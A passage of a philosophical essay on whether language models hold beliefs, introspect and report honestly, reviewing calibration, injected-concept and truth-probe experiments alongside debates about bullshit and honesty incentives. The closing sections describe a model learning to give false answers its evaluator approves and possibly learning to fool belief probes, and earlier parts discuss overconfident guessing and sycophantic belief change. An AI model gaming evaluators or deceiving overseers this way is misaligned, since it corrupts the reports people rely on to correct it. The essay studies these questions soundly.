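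Neither side can use these animals to test the broader claim that only a creature capable of consciousness has beliefs. Rats, monkeys and apes are probably conscious, so their success is compatible with both the claim and its denial. A pocket calculator could test the claim if it had beliefs, but applying the rule from the dots example would not give it beliefs, just as passing the kidney test would not give a risk calculator beliefs. Before crediting the pocket calculator with beliefs, even most critics of Searle would want its estimate to work more like a chimpanzee's, which changes when the chimpanzee finds that a stone made the noise.

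## Whether language models can detect and report their own states

Unlike a chimpanzee, a chatbot can be asked what it believes, but it would answer fluently whether or not it could detect its own states. Its training text contains many descriptions of what people think, feel and doubt, and it can imitate them. Researchers therefore need tests that a good imitator would fail. It also matters which honest reports require self-monitoring, since many don't.

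### Looking at the world instead of inward

If someone asks Ana whether she believes it is about to rain, she will probably look at the sky. The philosopher Alex Byrne defends an account of self-knowledge on which people find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. Singh and colleagues list this account among the alternatives to inner monitoring. Philosophers call the procedure transparent because a person looks through the question about the mind to a question about the world.

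A chatbot could report a belief without having a further state that represents that belief. To answer "Do you believe that Madrid is the capital of Spain?", it can work out what the capital is and say yes if the answer is Madrid. Whatever leads it to say "Madrid is the capital" would also lead it to say "I believe that Madrid is the capital", and both statements would match its belief. Most honest reports are even simpler, since they don't mention the speaker. A doctor who says that two drugs are safe to take together is talking about the drugs, and she is honest if her belief about them guides what she says.

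The procedure fails when a question really is about the speaker. A chatbot can find out what it believes now by considering Spain's capital again, but this won't tell it what it believed three replies ago or whether it was guessing then. Confidence is a borderline case. Ana can decide how sure to be by looking at how dark the clouds are, but a model that retrieves a fact from its weights has no comparable evidence to examine. It needs some signal of how reliable its retrieval is to say accurately, "I'm 70 per cent sure."

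A model might also learn about itself by simulation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. It predicted this behaviour better than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour, so it seems to have used information that the records lacked. Singh and colleagues point out that the first model could have worked out the answer it would give and then reported the requested feature of that answer. People do something similar when they imagine receiving an offer to find out whether they would accept it.

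The same overview describes another experiment, by Song and colleagues, in which models showed no such advantage. The team compared models' answers about whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

### How sure a model says it is

Researchers can ask a model how confident it is, or they can look at the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, report that token probabilities usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. They call this ability "sensitivity" and distinguish it from calibration, which is whether answers given with 75 per cent confidence are right 75 per cent of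 the time. A model that gave its confidence as 90 per cent every time and was right on 90 per cent of questions would be perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence would not help anyone find its mistakes.

Models often have information about their own reliability that they don't express in their answers. This may be partly due to training, since people who rate answers tend to prefer ones without expressions of doubt, and a model that learns from their ratings may learn to sound sure. Researchers disagree about how well models can assess their own reliability. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, finds that some teams report something like metacognition while others think models are far from judging their confidence well. The teams also define metacognition differently.

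The simplest practical test is whether a model declines to answer when it lacks the relevant knowledge. AA-Omniscience, a test run by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise declining to answer. Scores range from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20. Its net score is 60 − 20 = 40. Had it guessed on the 20 it declined and got 5 of them right, its score would have fallen to 65 − 35 = 30. If it has a probability *p* of being right about a question, answering changes its expected score by

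*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1,

which is positive whenever *p* is above one half. A model that knew exactly how reliable it was, and wanted the best score, would therefore still give some wrong answers. Frequent guessing can also have two quite different causes. The model may not notice that it lacks the answer, or it may have a usable signal of its ignorance and answer anyway. The second would be a failure of honesty, at least if the answer sounds certain, while the first is a failure of access.

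### Games that reward self-knowledge

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tried to avoid self-reports by adapting the opt-out tests that psychologists use with animals. In the Delegate Game, a model tries to get as many questions right as possible for its team. It sees a hard question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate whose record it has seen. A model that can tell which questions it would get wrong should pass those on. Ackerman had already tested each model on the same questions and so knew which ones it could answer.

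A model might pass on questions simply because they look hard. Ackerman therefore controlled statistically for each question's topic, length, share of non-letter characters and, where available, human difficulty rating. For some models, he also controlled for the model's own guess about how many college-educated people would know the answer. The result is a partial correlation between the model's decision and its earlier success. A value of 0 means that the two are unrelated after these controls, and 1 means that they match perfectly.

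Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the highest value was 0.3. But earlier success is a crude stand-in for confidence, because a model can be sure and wrong. For multiple-choice questions, Ackerman also used the entropy of the model's earlier answer, which measures how widely it spread its probability over the options:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

A model that gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each has an entropy of 0.24 bits. If it gives all four 0.25, the entropy is 2 bits. Decisions followed entropy more closely than they followed success, with a partial correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model. Newer models generally did better, and the newest in the study dates from August 2025.

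Most models used this information badly. Several delegated factual questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Nearly 30 per cent of the surface cues that predicted delegation were misleading in this way. Some models hardly ever deferred, even to a teammate with a perfect record, and OpenAI's models were almost always too inclined to answer questions themselves. A team can outperform both of its members if the model keeps the right questions, but only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team did, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

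The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question from the earlier test and a message that its previous answer was wrong, but it doesn't see that answer. To follow the instruction to choose a different one, it has to work out what it would have said. Because models sometimes change their answers for no clear reason, Ackerman also ran a version in which the message said only that the response had got lost. If *g* is the rate of changed answers in the game and *n* the rate after the neutral message, the score is

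(*g* − *n*)/(1 − *n*).

A model that changes 20 per cent of its answers after the neutral message and 60 per cent in the game scores 0.5, which is about the highest score any of the models got.

Ackerman considered whether a model could raise its score by choosing at random, picking implausible options or adding noise to its decisions. Only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 had success on both sets of multiple-choice questions that these strategies didn't explain. When these models changed an answer, they tended to switch to the option they had previously ranked second. This is good evidence that the answer they were likely to give influenced their choice, though a model could produce the same result by simulating its answer and then avoiding it.

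Carruthers's first-order explanation of animal experiments also fits the Delegate Game. A model could pass on a question whenever no answer stood out, without representing that it was unsure. If a user only wants to know whether to rely on a chatbot's answer, this rule would be enough.

### Thoughts that researchers inject

Ackerman had to infer what state each model was in. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, got round this problem by putting a known state into the model. The experiments used several versions of Anthropic's Claude. To find a pattern of activations for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations on the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Adding this pattern to the activations in one layer gives

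*h′* = *h* + *αv*,

where *h* is the original list of activations, *v* the pattern for the word and *α* the strength of the injection.

Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its mind and asked whether it detected one. With the injection at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected it and identified the word on about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. In one example, Lindsey made the injected pattern by comparing text in capital letters with ordinary text. The model reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could have revealed the injection.

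Lindsey tested whether injections just make the model more inclined to say yes by asking it unrelated questions to which it normally answered no. The injections did not make it say yes more often. Lindsey also tested whether the model claimed to detect a thought just to have a reason to talk about the injected concept, such as bread. When the prompt also invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, the model still detected the injection on 18 per cent of 50 trials.

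Lindsey sets four conditions for calling a report introspective. It must be accurate. It must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. The state must influence the report internally, so a model that infers its state by reading what it has already written does not qualify. And the model must have an internal representation of the state itself, not just translate the state into words. If researchers stimulated the activations for "love", the model might begin "I am thinking about" and then produce "love" as the most likely next word, without first recognizing its state. Asking the model a yes-or-no question about its state makes this less likely, since "yes" is not part of the pattern for "love". Lindsey accepts that this is only indirect evidence for the fourth condition.

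Even successful reports may contain invented details. The model described the injected thought about shouting as overly intense and said that it stood out unnaturally, but the experiment verified only that the model had detected the thought and named it correctly. To report an inner state honestly, a model would have to leave out such details or have some way to check them.

Another of Lindsey's experiments shows how a report about an intention can go wrong. Lindsey asked the model which word came to mind when it read a sentence, then forced its reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model normally said it was an accident. But if Lindsey injected the pattern for "bread" into its activations from before the reply, the model more often said it had meant the word, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Its answer therefore depended on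 something about its earlier state, not only on whether the word fitted the conversation. Its claim to have intended the word may have been sincere, even though Lindsey had planted the intention.

### Whether the prompt gives the answer away

Singh and colleagues set a stricter standard for introspection. The task must require privileged access, so that nobody could answer correctly from the prompt alone. It must also require what they call second-order computation, in which the system represents something about its own representations, such as "I produced that answer by guessing". They compare this to a program that can both use the values in its memory and get descriptions of them.

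Apparent self-knowledge can easily fail the first condition. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly reports its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. Comsa and Shanahan reported this result, but Song and colleagues found that a different model could infer the temperature equally well from the same text. The first model may therefore have relied on noticing that its sentence was strange, which any reader could do.

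Singh and colleagues suspected a similar problem in an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, in which models learned to predict labels that summarised their own activations. The models produced these activations while reading sentences about behaviour, such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried". Because the labels partly reflected whether the behaviour was wrong, a model could learn to predict them by judging the behaviour. When Singh and colleagues built new labels unrelated to right and wrong, the models did little better than if they had always chosen the more common label.

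Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, asked whether models could report the strength of their own beliefs. They gave a model a question with a false hint, such as a statement attributed to *Encyclopaedia Britannica* that Fiat made the Infiniti QX, a Nissan car. As the model reasoned, they checked at many points whether they could decode "Nissan" or "Fiat" from its activations. They measured the strength of each belief by the share of points at which they could decode that answer.

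They then divided these scores into low, medium and high. After seeing 30 labelled examples, the models had to label new questions without being told what the labels meant. Llama and Gemma models labelled 42 to 54 per cent of the factual questions correctly, where guessing would give 33 per cent. But Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the names involved, as the network encodes them before any processing, and these classifiers were right on 48 to 57 per cent. They suggest that a property of the names, such as how common they are, may reveal the correct label.

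Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also injected the false answer into Gemma's activations without changing the question. Gemma then rated its belief in the false answer as high in 47 per cent of cases, up from 17 per cent. This makes it harder to say that the model was responding only to the text. Singh and colleagues reply that a model computing something from the names would also change its output if an injection disturbed its representation of them. I think this reply succeeds against the claim that the model was monitoring itself, but the experiment does show that a change inside the model can alter its report.

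### Something unusual or something injected

Lindsey's experiment does require privileged access, since the prompt is the same with and without the injection. Singh and colleagues doubt that it shows anything second-order. Every injection also made the model's state unusual, so a general sensitivity to anything unusual would have produced the same answers. They therefore added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept. This could make the model's state unusual without an injection.

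Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when they had to choose between an injected thought and no interference, but they also often reported an injection after the gaslight prompt. When Singh and colleagues added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text, Llama did little better than chance and usually chose the injection, while Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result but failed the harder version.

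These models evidently can't tell where an unusual state came from. But a person may know that a tune is stuck in their head without knowing what put it there, and Singh and colleagues agree that a real inner monitor could also fail to identify a state's source. They add that passing their test would not establish second-order computation either, since a model could learn a separate sign for each kind of interference. Their result therefore counts against the claim that models recognise injections as injections, but leaves open whether models represent their own states in some less specific way.

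Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found a different limitation in two large open models. The models could often detect that something had happened without identifying the injected concept. Such a model could warn a user that something was wrong, but its account of the problem would be unreliable.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) answered some of these objections with a harder task. They showed models ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of the words or at none, and asked for the label of the affected word or "none". They scored only the first token of the reply, so the model could not draw on anything it had already written. Nor could it tell which of the ten positions had changed from a general feeling of oddness.

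| Model | Found the injected position | Said "none" when there was no injection |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 3 4B** | 54% | 89% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 44% | 63% |
| **Gemma 3 12B** | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the positions would succeed 10 per cent of the time. The figures somewhat overstate the models' ability, because Zou and colleagues kept only the concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. Still, neither random changes of the same size nor putting the concept's name into the text produced the effect.

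Zou and colleagues reject the contrast between detecting an anomaly and introspecting. They count noticing an internal change as introspection if the report depends internally on that change and isn't a direct translation of it into words. Singh and colleagues could answer that a model may find an odd position among its activations the same way it finds an odd word in a sentence. For honesty, the label "introspection" matters less than whether the reports reliably match the states they describe, and in these experiments they do so only some of the time.

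### How a detected state becomes a report

Researchers can examine a network's internals to see why a report fails, which is much harder to do with a monkey. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B detects injected concepts. By default, certain features in the model's later layers push it to answer no when asked whether it detects one. An injection activates features in earlier layers, which suppress these later ones. Different concepts activate different early features, but they all act on largely the same later ones. Naming the concept depends on mostly separate mechanisms, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding.

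Before its developers turned it into an assistant, the same network reported an injection about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. To find out when the ability to detect injections appears, Macar and colleagues studied OLMo, a model whose developers published copies from each stage of training. OLMo began to distinguish trials with an injection from those without one after training on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, but not after training to imitate good answers. Nobody had designed the preference training to produce introspection, and it had this effect with preferences about almost any subject.

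Later training also suppressed the ability. Macar and colleagues removed a refusal-related direction from Gemma's activations. At the injection strength they used for this test, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose only from 0 to 7.3 per cent. They suggest that models learn to deny having thoughts or inner states as part of learning to refuse requests. If so, many of Gemma's original "no" answers were given even though its activations contained usable evidence of the injection.

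Zou and colleagues found a similar division in their smaller models. One group of components affects whether the model reports any change, and another helps select the position. When the researchers reset the first group to its normal values, the model tended to answer "none" even though the second group still carried information about the position. This is a failure of reporting rather than detection, so researchers can't infer from a denial that the model lacks the information. The denial needn't be a lie, because nothing in the experiment shows that the model believes there was an injection when it answers.

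In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic describe a set of representations in a model's intermediate layers that the model can put into words. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, see several close similarities between this set and the workspace that, on one theory of the human brain, makes information available for reasoning and speech. Block calls that kind of availability access consciousness. Whether a model also feels anything is a further question, and people often try to settle it by asking the model.

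### Models' reports about their own consciousness

Most chatbots say they are not conscious, but Berg and colleagues (2025) found that certain prompts often change this answer. They told GPT, Claude and Gemini models to direct their attention to their own processing, for example to "focus on focus itself", and then asked about subjective experience. The models frequently reported having it, but almost always denied it under the control prompts. The team also identified features in Llama 3.3 70B associated with deception and role-play. Suppressing these features made the model more likely to claim consciousness, and strengthening them made it less likely. This might suggest that the usual denials are insincere.

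Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*, tested the denials more directly with truth probes. They asked models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion weights about 50 general questions, such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?", and asked the same questions about humans and language models in general. They trained the probes on questions with known answers, including cases where instructions forced the model to answer wrongly. Their most accurate probe gave these average results for Qwen 3 32B, where 1 means "yes".

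| Who the question was about | The model's answer | The probe's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans** | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| **Language models in general** | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| **The model itself** | 0.16 | 0.09 |

When Kaiser and Enderby told the model always to say yes, it said that it was conscious, but the probe's estimate stayed below 0.35. They also tried two other kinds of probe. One largely followed the forced answer, its estimate rising from about 0.15 to 0.77. Both tended to classify "you are not conscious" as false, which taken alone would cast doubt on the denials. Kaiser and Enderby trust these two probes less because the instructions to answer yes or no swayed them more and because they were less accurate on questions with known answers. The models' written reasoning also showed that negated questions sometimes confused the models.

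The two studies may be compatible. Kaiser and Enderby suggest that the features Berg and colleagues called deceptive may track compliance with the model's later training. Suppressing them would then change the model's belief about itself rather than uncover a hidden one. Alternatively, instructing the model to focus on its own processing may create states that it interprets as experience and that it lacks when someone simply asks about experience. Kaiser and Enderby propose applying truth probes to answers given after such instructions, which would help distinguish a change in belief from a change in what the model is willing to say.

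Kaiser and Enderby go further and treat sincere denials as evidence that these models are not sentient. That seems too strong, because the model gave nearly the same answers about itself as about language models in general. It may have answered by the transparent procedure, using what it has read to consider whether systems like it are conscious. Such an answer would be honest but not based on inner observation. The probe result has a similar weakness. "Language models are not conscious" is a common claim, so a probe that detected common claims would give the same reading as one that detected the model's beliefs.

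The same caution applies to a model that sincerely says it is conscious. In Lindsey's experiments, the researcher knew which concept had been injected into the network and could check the model's report against it. Nobody can inject a known feeling to test whether a model reports feelings accurately, so a truth probe can at most help show that the model believes what it says about its experience.

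## What caring about truth could consist in

A chatbot that believes something and has access to that belief may still say something else. When someone could profit from lying and doesn't, a common explanation is that they care about the truth. Harry Frankfurt complicates this explanation in *On Bullshit* by pointing out that liars also have to pay attention to the truth.

### Liars, bullshitters and careless talkers

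An estate agent who knows that a roof leaks but tells a buyer it is sound is lying. An agent who says that every roof is sound without having looked at any of them is bullshitting. *On Bullshit* (Batista, 2020) quotes Frankfurt's remark that the liar and the truth-teller are on opposite sides "in the same game". Both respond to the facts as they understand them, the liar by hiding them and the truth-teller by reporting them. The bullshitter ignores the facts, which is why Frankfurt calls bullshit "a greater enemy of the truth than lies are". He adds that someone who bullshits too often may lose the habit of noticing how things are.

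Reitsma (2025), in *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation*, quotes Frankfurt's related point that a liar must have a view about what is true, while a bullshitter doesn't need one. Bullshitters may still deceive people about what they are doing. Frankfurt says they misrepresent their "enterprise", in a passage reproduced in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*. The second agent, for example, lets buyers think he is describing the house.

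People use "caring about truth" for two virtues that Bernard Williams distinguishes in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). Accuracy is taking care to acquire true beliefs, and sincerity is saying what one believes. An estate agent who climbs a ladder to find out exactly which faults in a house he has to hide, then lies about them, has some accuracy but no sincerity. If a neighbour believes every rumour about the house and repeats it in good faith, he is sincere but has little accuracy. An honest report requires only sincerity.

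### Whether ChatGPT bullshits

In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT is a bullshitter whether or not it has intentions. If it has no intentions, it does not intend to tell the truth. If it has some, they presumably fit its design, and its developers designed it to produce convincing, human-sounding text. Either way, the philosophers say, it is indifferent to the truth, even when it gives a correct answer. They call this "soft" bullshit if the speaker does not intend to mislead anyone about what it is doing, and "hard" bullshit if it does. They are sure that ChatGPT produces the soft kind and think it may produce the hard kind.

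Fisher (2024) replies that a system without mental states may not be able to say anything. Wind in the trees can make a sound like "shhh", but it isn't telling anyone to be quiet. Fisher therefore proposes a definition that doesn't mention the speaker's mind. On this definition, a system is "mindlessly bullshitting" if it answers a factual question without first assessing whether its answer is true.

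In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT about the time when John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond. Fisher knew of no such event, but the chatbot set it in the summer of 1992 and described how Major climbed out soaked and smiling. In November it answered the same prompt by saying there was no record of the incident, though other users still got invented stories. Fisher argues that a chatbot would stop bullshitting if it checked its answers before the user saw them, for example by looking them up or passing a calculation to other software. The check need not be a good one, because a person who trusts a bad encyclopedia is mistaken, not bullshitting. Fisher also imagines a system that checks its answers and releases only the ones it judges false, and suggests that this would be more like lying.

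Fisher assumes that a model generating text in the ordinary way does not assess what it writes. The experiments with truth probes make this doubtful, although there is less evidence that what the probes detect affects the model's answers. A model might therefore bullshit about some subjects but not others.

Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, argues that Fisher and other critics have at best partly answered Hicks, Humphries and Slater on their own terms. His own objection is that a bullshitter must have an ulterior motive, a point he summarises for a general audience in *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025). An actor rehearsing a script is indifferent to whether the lines are true, but nobody would call this bullshitting. Routledge also denies that models are indifferent to truth. A compass responds only to the earth's magnetic field, but it helps people find geographic north.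 Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is the one that makes the sentence true.

The actor is a good counterexample to the claim that indifference to truth is enough for bullshit, although Hicks, Humphries and Slater could limit their definition to cases where the listener wants facts. The compass supports a weaker conclusion than Routledge draws from it. If someone holds a magnet next to a compass, the needle follows the magnet. Similarly, a model that only predicts text will produce falsehoods when they are the likely continuation. Its answers may be accurate in normal conditions without anything in the model to keep them accurate when conditions change.

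Training could give a model something like care for truth, or it could make the model more indifferent to it. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) blames reinforcement learning from human feedback for what he calls "structural indifference", because raters prefer confident answers, which rewards models for seeming reliable. His claim that truth has no effect on the reward is too strong, because raters mark down errors they notice, and developers also train models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers software can check. But his account is plausible for questions on which raters can't tell a right answer from a confident wrong one.

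### Caring as a feeling

Caring about truth could mean having feelings about it, which by definition requires experience. But an honest report doesn't need such feelings. A railway clerk who tells a passenger that the next train leaves at 10.15, because he believes it does, has reported honestly even if he feels nothing about the truth.

Feelings may matter more to honesty over time. Someone who feels guilty after lying has a reason to avoid it even when nobody would find out. But feelings can also lead people to lie, as when someone is too embarrassed to admit a mistake. If guilt is useful because it counts against lying, another state that counted against lying just as strongly would have the same effect on what a speaker says.

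### Caring as a goal

Caring could also be a goal or desire. It would have to be a desire to tell other people what one believes, or at least not to mislead them. A desire to know the truth isn't enough, because the lying estate agent has that too.

The clerk may have no such desire. He may only want to get through his shift, and giving the time he believes is right is the easiest way to deal with the question. An honest report requires some reason to speak and no stronger reason to say something false. Many honest reports probably happen this way.

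Whether having a goal requires experience depends on what a goal is. Frankish credited ChatGPT with the desire to play the chat game because this helps to predict its answers. On that approach, a system could want to be honest without feeling anything. Someone who thinks wanting something involves being pleased at the prospect of it would disagree, but could still accept that a machine has a state that steers it towards honest answers as a desire would.

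### Caring as answerability

A speaker may also care about truth by accepting the rules that govern assertion. According to Timothy Williamson, the main rule is that one should assert only what one knows. Other philosophers require only belief or good evidence. Robert Brandom describes asserting as taking on a responsibility to give reasons if asked. On this view, a speaker who asserts something invites others to rely on it and becomes answerable to them.

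These rules can require more than honesty does. DeVilling describes a model that is 70 per cent confident in each of its answers to 50 trivia questions and gets 35 of them right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it states every answer without expressing any doubt, so users cannot tell that they should expect 15 mistakes. Each answer is the model's best guess, so it is honest by Friedl and colleagues' definition. A critic could still say that the model should not have asserted it without a qualification.

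Philosophers disagree about whether chatbots are subject to such rules at all. DeVilling thinks that, for practical purposes, they are. If a chatbot without access to shipping records tells a customer that a package should arrive in three to five days, its statement functions as a claim to know, and the customer may rely on it. Fisher avoids calling models speakers because assertion normally requires intentions. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn think a system can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and the people it deals with can sanction it. They think models trained to be correct may meet the first condition but fail the second.

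Their second condition might require conscious experience, depending on what counts as a sanction. If a sanction has to hurt, a system that feels nothing can't receive one. If it only has to give the speaker a reason to do better next time, then a loss of trust could be a sanction for any system that keeps track of its reputation and acts to protect it. Most chatbots don't do this across conversations, and the developer usually bears the consequences of their mistakes.

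Decades earlier, Williams had proposed a different condition, that only a speaker that could be insincere can be sincere. In *Deciding to Believe*, he imagined a machine that gathers information and prints out whatever its internal states represent. He denied that it makes assertions in the full sense, because it can't hold anything back or say something other than what it represents. This condition would rule out thermometers, but it might include a language model, since a model can represent a statement as false and produce it anyway. Whether that is insincere depends on whether the model is performing or asserting.

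An honest report doesn't seem to require answerability. Someone who writes in a private diary that she regrets her marriage, then burns the diary that night, has recorded what she believes without becoming answerable to anyone. Answerability matters more to the people who have to rely on a speaker, because it lets them correct a speaker who misleads them.

### The aim of belief

Williams also wrote in *Deciding to Believe* that beliefs aim at truth. If someone offers Ana a thousand pounds to believe that it is raining, she can pretend to believe it, or stand under a sprinkler to try to make herself believe it, but she can't believe it just because of the money. She can decide to *imagine* that it is raining whenever she likes, though.

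David Velleman later used this idea to explain what distinguishes belief from imagining and assuming. In all three, a person treats something as true, but only belief responds to evidence so as to get the truth right. According to Velleman, parts of the mind can regulate beliefs in this way without the person intending it, much as the body regulates its temperature. Other philosophers understand the aim of belief as a standard, by which a belief is correct if and only if it is true.

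Wishful thinking is an obvious difficulty for the view that belief aims at truth, because people believe things against the evidence. A defender can reply that a belief can aim at truth and miss it, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood. David Owens raises a subtler objection. People can weigh their aims against one another, as when someone gives up looking for the best restaurant because it is getting late. Someone guessing the answer to a quiz question can likewise decide that it is time to settle on one. Nobody can decide to settle on a belief in this way, which suggests that "aim" is at best a metaphor for how evidence controls belief.

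Even if "belief aims at truth" is only a metaphor, it describes something honest reports need, which is belief regulated by evidence. If a state did not respond to evidence, it would be hard to call it a belief, and a statement that matched it would not be an honest report. Regulation by evidence does not obviously require experience. The chimpanzees that changed boxes after seeing a stone were presumably conscious, but the explanation of their choices did not depend on that. Philosophers who think belief needs a conscious believer will say that regulation by evidence isn't enough for belief, but that is a separate objection.

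Language models meet this condition unevenly. When a model accepts a false claim after training on thousands of invented documents, its belief responds to what looks like evidence, as would the belief of a person who had read only forged newspapers. But a model that agrees that Barcelona is the capital of Spain because friends should trust each other is responding to something that isn't evidence, and the regulation has failed if its belief really changed.

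Regulation by evidence can't explain honesty by itself, because a competent liar's beliefs respond to evidence too.

### A forecaster who cares only about money

If honesty needs none of these kinds of caring, self-interest should be able to produce it alone. The meteorologist Glenn Brier published a way of scoring forecasts in 1950 that comes close to doing so. Suppose that a forecaster says the probability of rain is *q*. If it rains, she pays a penalty of (1 − *q*)², and if it doesn't, she pays *q*². If she really believes that the probability is *p*, she expects to pay

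*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

What she says doesn't affect the last term. The first term is zero if *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so she does best by stating exactly what she believes. If she believes the chance of rain is 70 per cent, her expected penalty is 0.21 for saying so and 0.30 for saying 100 per cent.

Her report is honest, and it matches her belief by no coincidence, since she would have said something different if she had believed something different. She needs no feelings about truth and no desire to inform anyone, and she is answerable only in the sense that she is penalized for her errors. But the example assumes that she has a degree of belief, and therefore that something in her responds to evidence. It shows that a report can be honest without the other kinds of caring.

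The penalty also encourages what Williams called accuracy. If the forecaster could find out for certain whether it would rain, her expected penalty would fall from 0.21 to zero, so she should be willing to accept up to 0.21 in other penalties to find out. Someone watching her consult satellite pictures and then announce exactly what she had concluded might think she was devoted to the truth.

Now suppose her employer likes confident forecasts and adds a bonus of 0.4 times the probability she states. If she believes the probability is 70 per cent, her prospects are as follows.

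| Stated chance of rain | Expected penalty | Bonus | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| **70%** | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| **80%** | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| **90%** | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| **100%** | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Her best report is now 90 per cent. In general, the bonus raises her best report by 20 percentage points, up to the maximum of 100. A listener who knew about the bonus could subtract 20 points from most of her forecasts to recover her beliefs. But she would say "100 per cent" whether she believed 80 per cent or 99, so nobody could tell from that forecast which she believed.

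Caring about honesty would reduce the exaggeration. Suppose that misreporting her belief bothers the forecaster, and that this costs her *k*(*q* − *p*)². Her best report is then

*q* = *p* + 0.2/(1 + *k*).

If *k* is 3, she says 75 per cent. However much she dislikes misreporting, she still exaggerates a little, because she is weighing honesty against money. She would say exactly 70 per cent only if she treated honesty as a rule she would not break for the bonus. The formula also applies to a machine with a built-in penalty for misreporting, whether or not the machine feels the penalty.

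### What rewards can teach a machine

The forecaster's desires stay the same throughout, and somebody pays her for each forecast. As Friedl and colleagues point out in their June 2026 paper, developers of AI systems face a different problem. People need to be able to get honest answers from a chatbot just by asking, but a chatbot in use normally gets no reward for an individual answer. Training therefore has to give it goals that produce honest answers without such rewards.

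Friedl and colleagues first show that rewarding true answers encourages honest ones. They imagine a football referee who can't see whether a player is offside and relies on reports from the linesmen. If he is later rewarded for every call that an infallible video review confirms, his best policy is to say what he thinks is most likely, even though he will sometimes be wrong. They also prove that if a system is capable enough, and its observations are enough to settle the question, its honest answers will be exactly the true ones.

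The proof applies only to a system that makes a single decision and whose answer affects nothing except its reward. The best answer must also depend on how the world is. The system must divide the world into the same variables as its developers do, and it must not be mistaken about what it observes. The requirement that the answer affect only the reward is a considerable restriction, because people act on what chatbots tell them.

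Real evaluators also make mistakes. Random ones need not do much harm. Suppose that a system thinks a statement is 70 per cent likely to be true, and that its evaluator gives the wrong mark 10 per cent of the time for no particular reason. Answering "true" earns the reward with probability

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66,

while answering "false" earns it with probability 0.34, so the honest answer is still better. But if the system can learn to predict that the evaluator will approve of a certain kind of false answer, giving that answer pays better than honesty.

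The impossibility result concerns an evaluator that makes mistakes only outside training. To prove it, Friedl and colleagues compare a system that aims to give the most likely answer with one that aims to match the evaluator. Both goals lead to the same answers in training, so a method that does not favor one capable system over another may produce either one.

According to the abstract, no training based only on feedback about behaviour can be certain to produce an honest system, but the theorem covers only methods that don't favour some systems over others that do equally well in training. Real methods do favour some, because some solutions are easier for a network to learn. Nobody has shown that they favour honest systems, but the theorem doesn't rule it out. It also leaves open whether developers could reward a system for reports that match what they read from its activations, which Friedl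 and colleagues suggest as a subject for future work. That would require probes that measure belief reliably, and the system might learn to fool them.

### One honest report and an honest disposition

The forecaster believes on both days that the probability is 70 per cent. She says 70 per cent on Monday, when only the Brier penalty applies, and 90 per cent on Tuesday, when the bonus is added. On both days she was disposed to say whatever was best rewarded, and on Monday this happened to be what she believed.

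One honest report is therefore weak evidence of how a speaker would behave under other incentives. Whether a speaker has a lasting disposition to be honest depends on what the speaker would say if lying were better rewarded, if nobody could check, or if the listener wanted a different answer. Such dispositions come in degrees. One person might refuse to lie for a small bonus but give in to a threat, while another might resist both.

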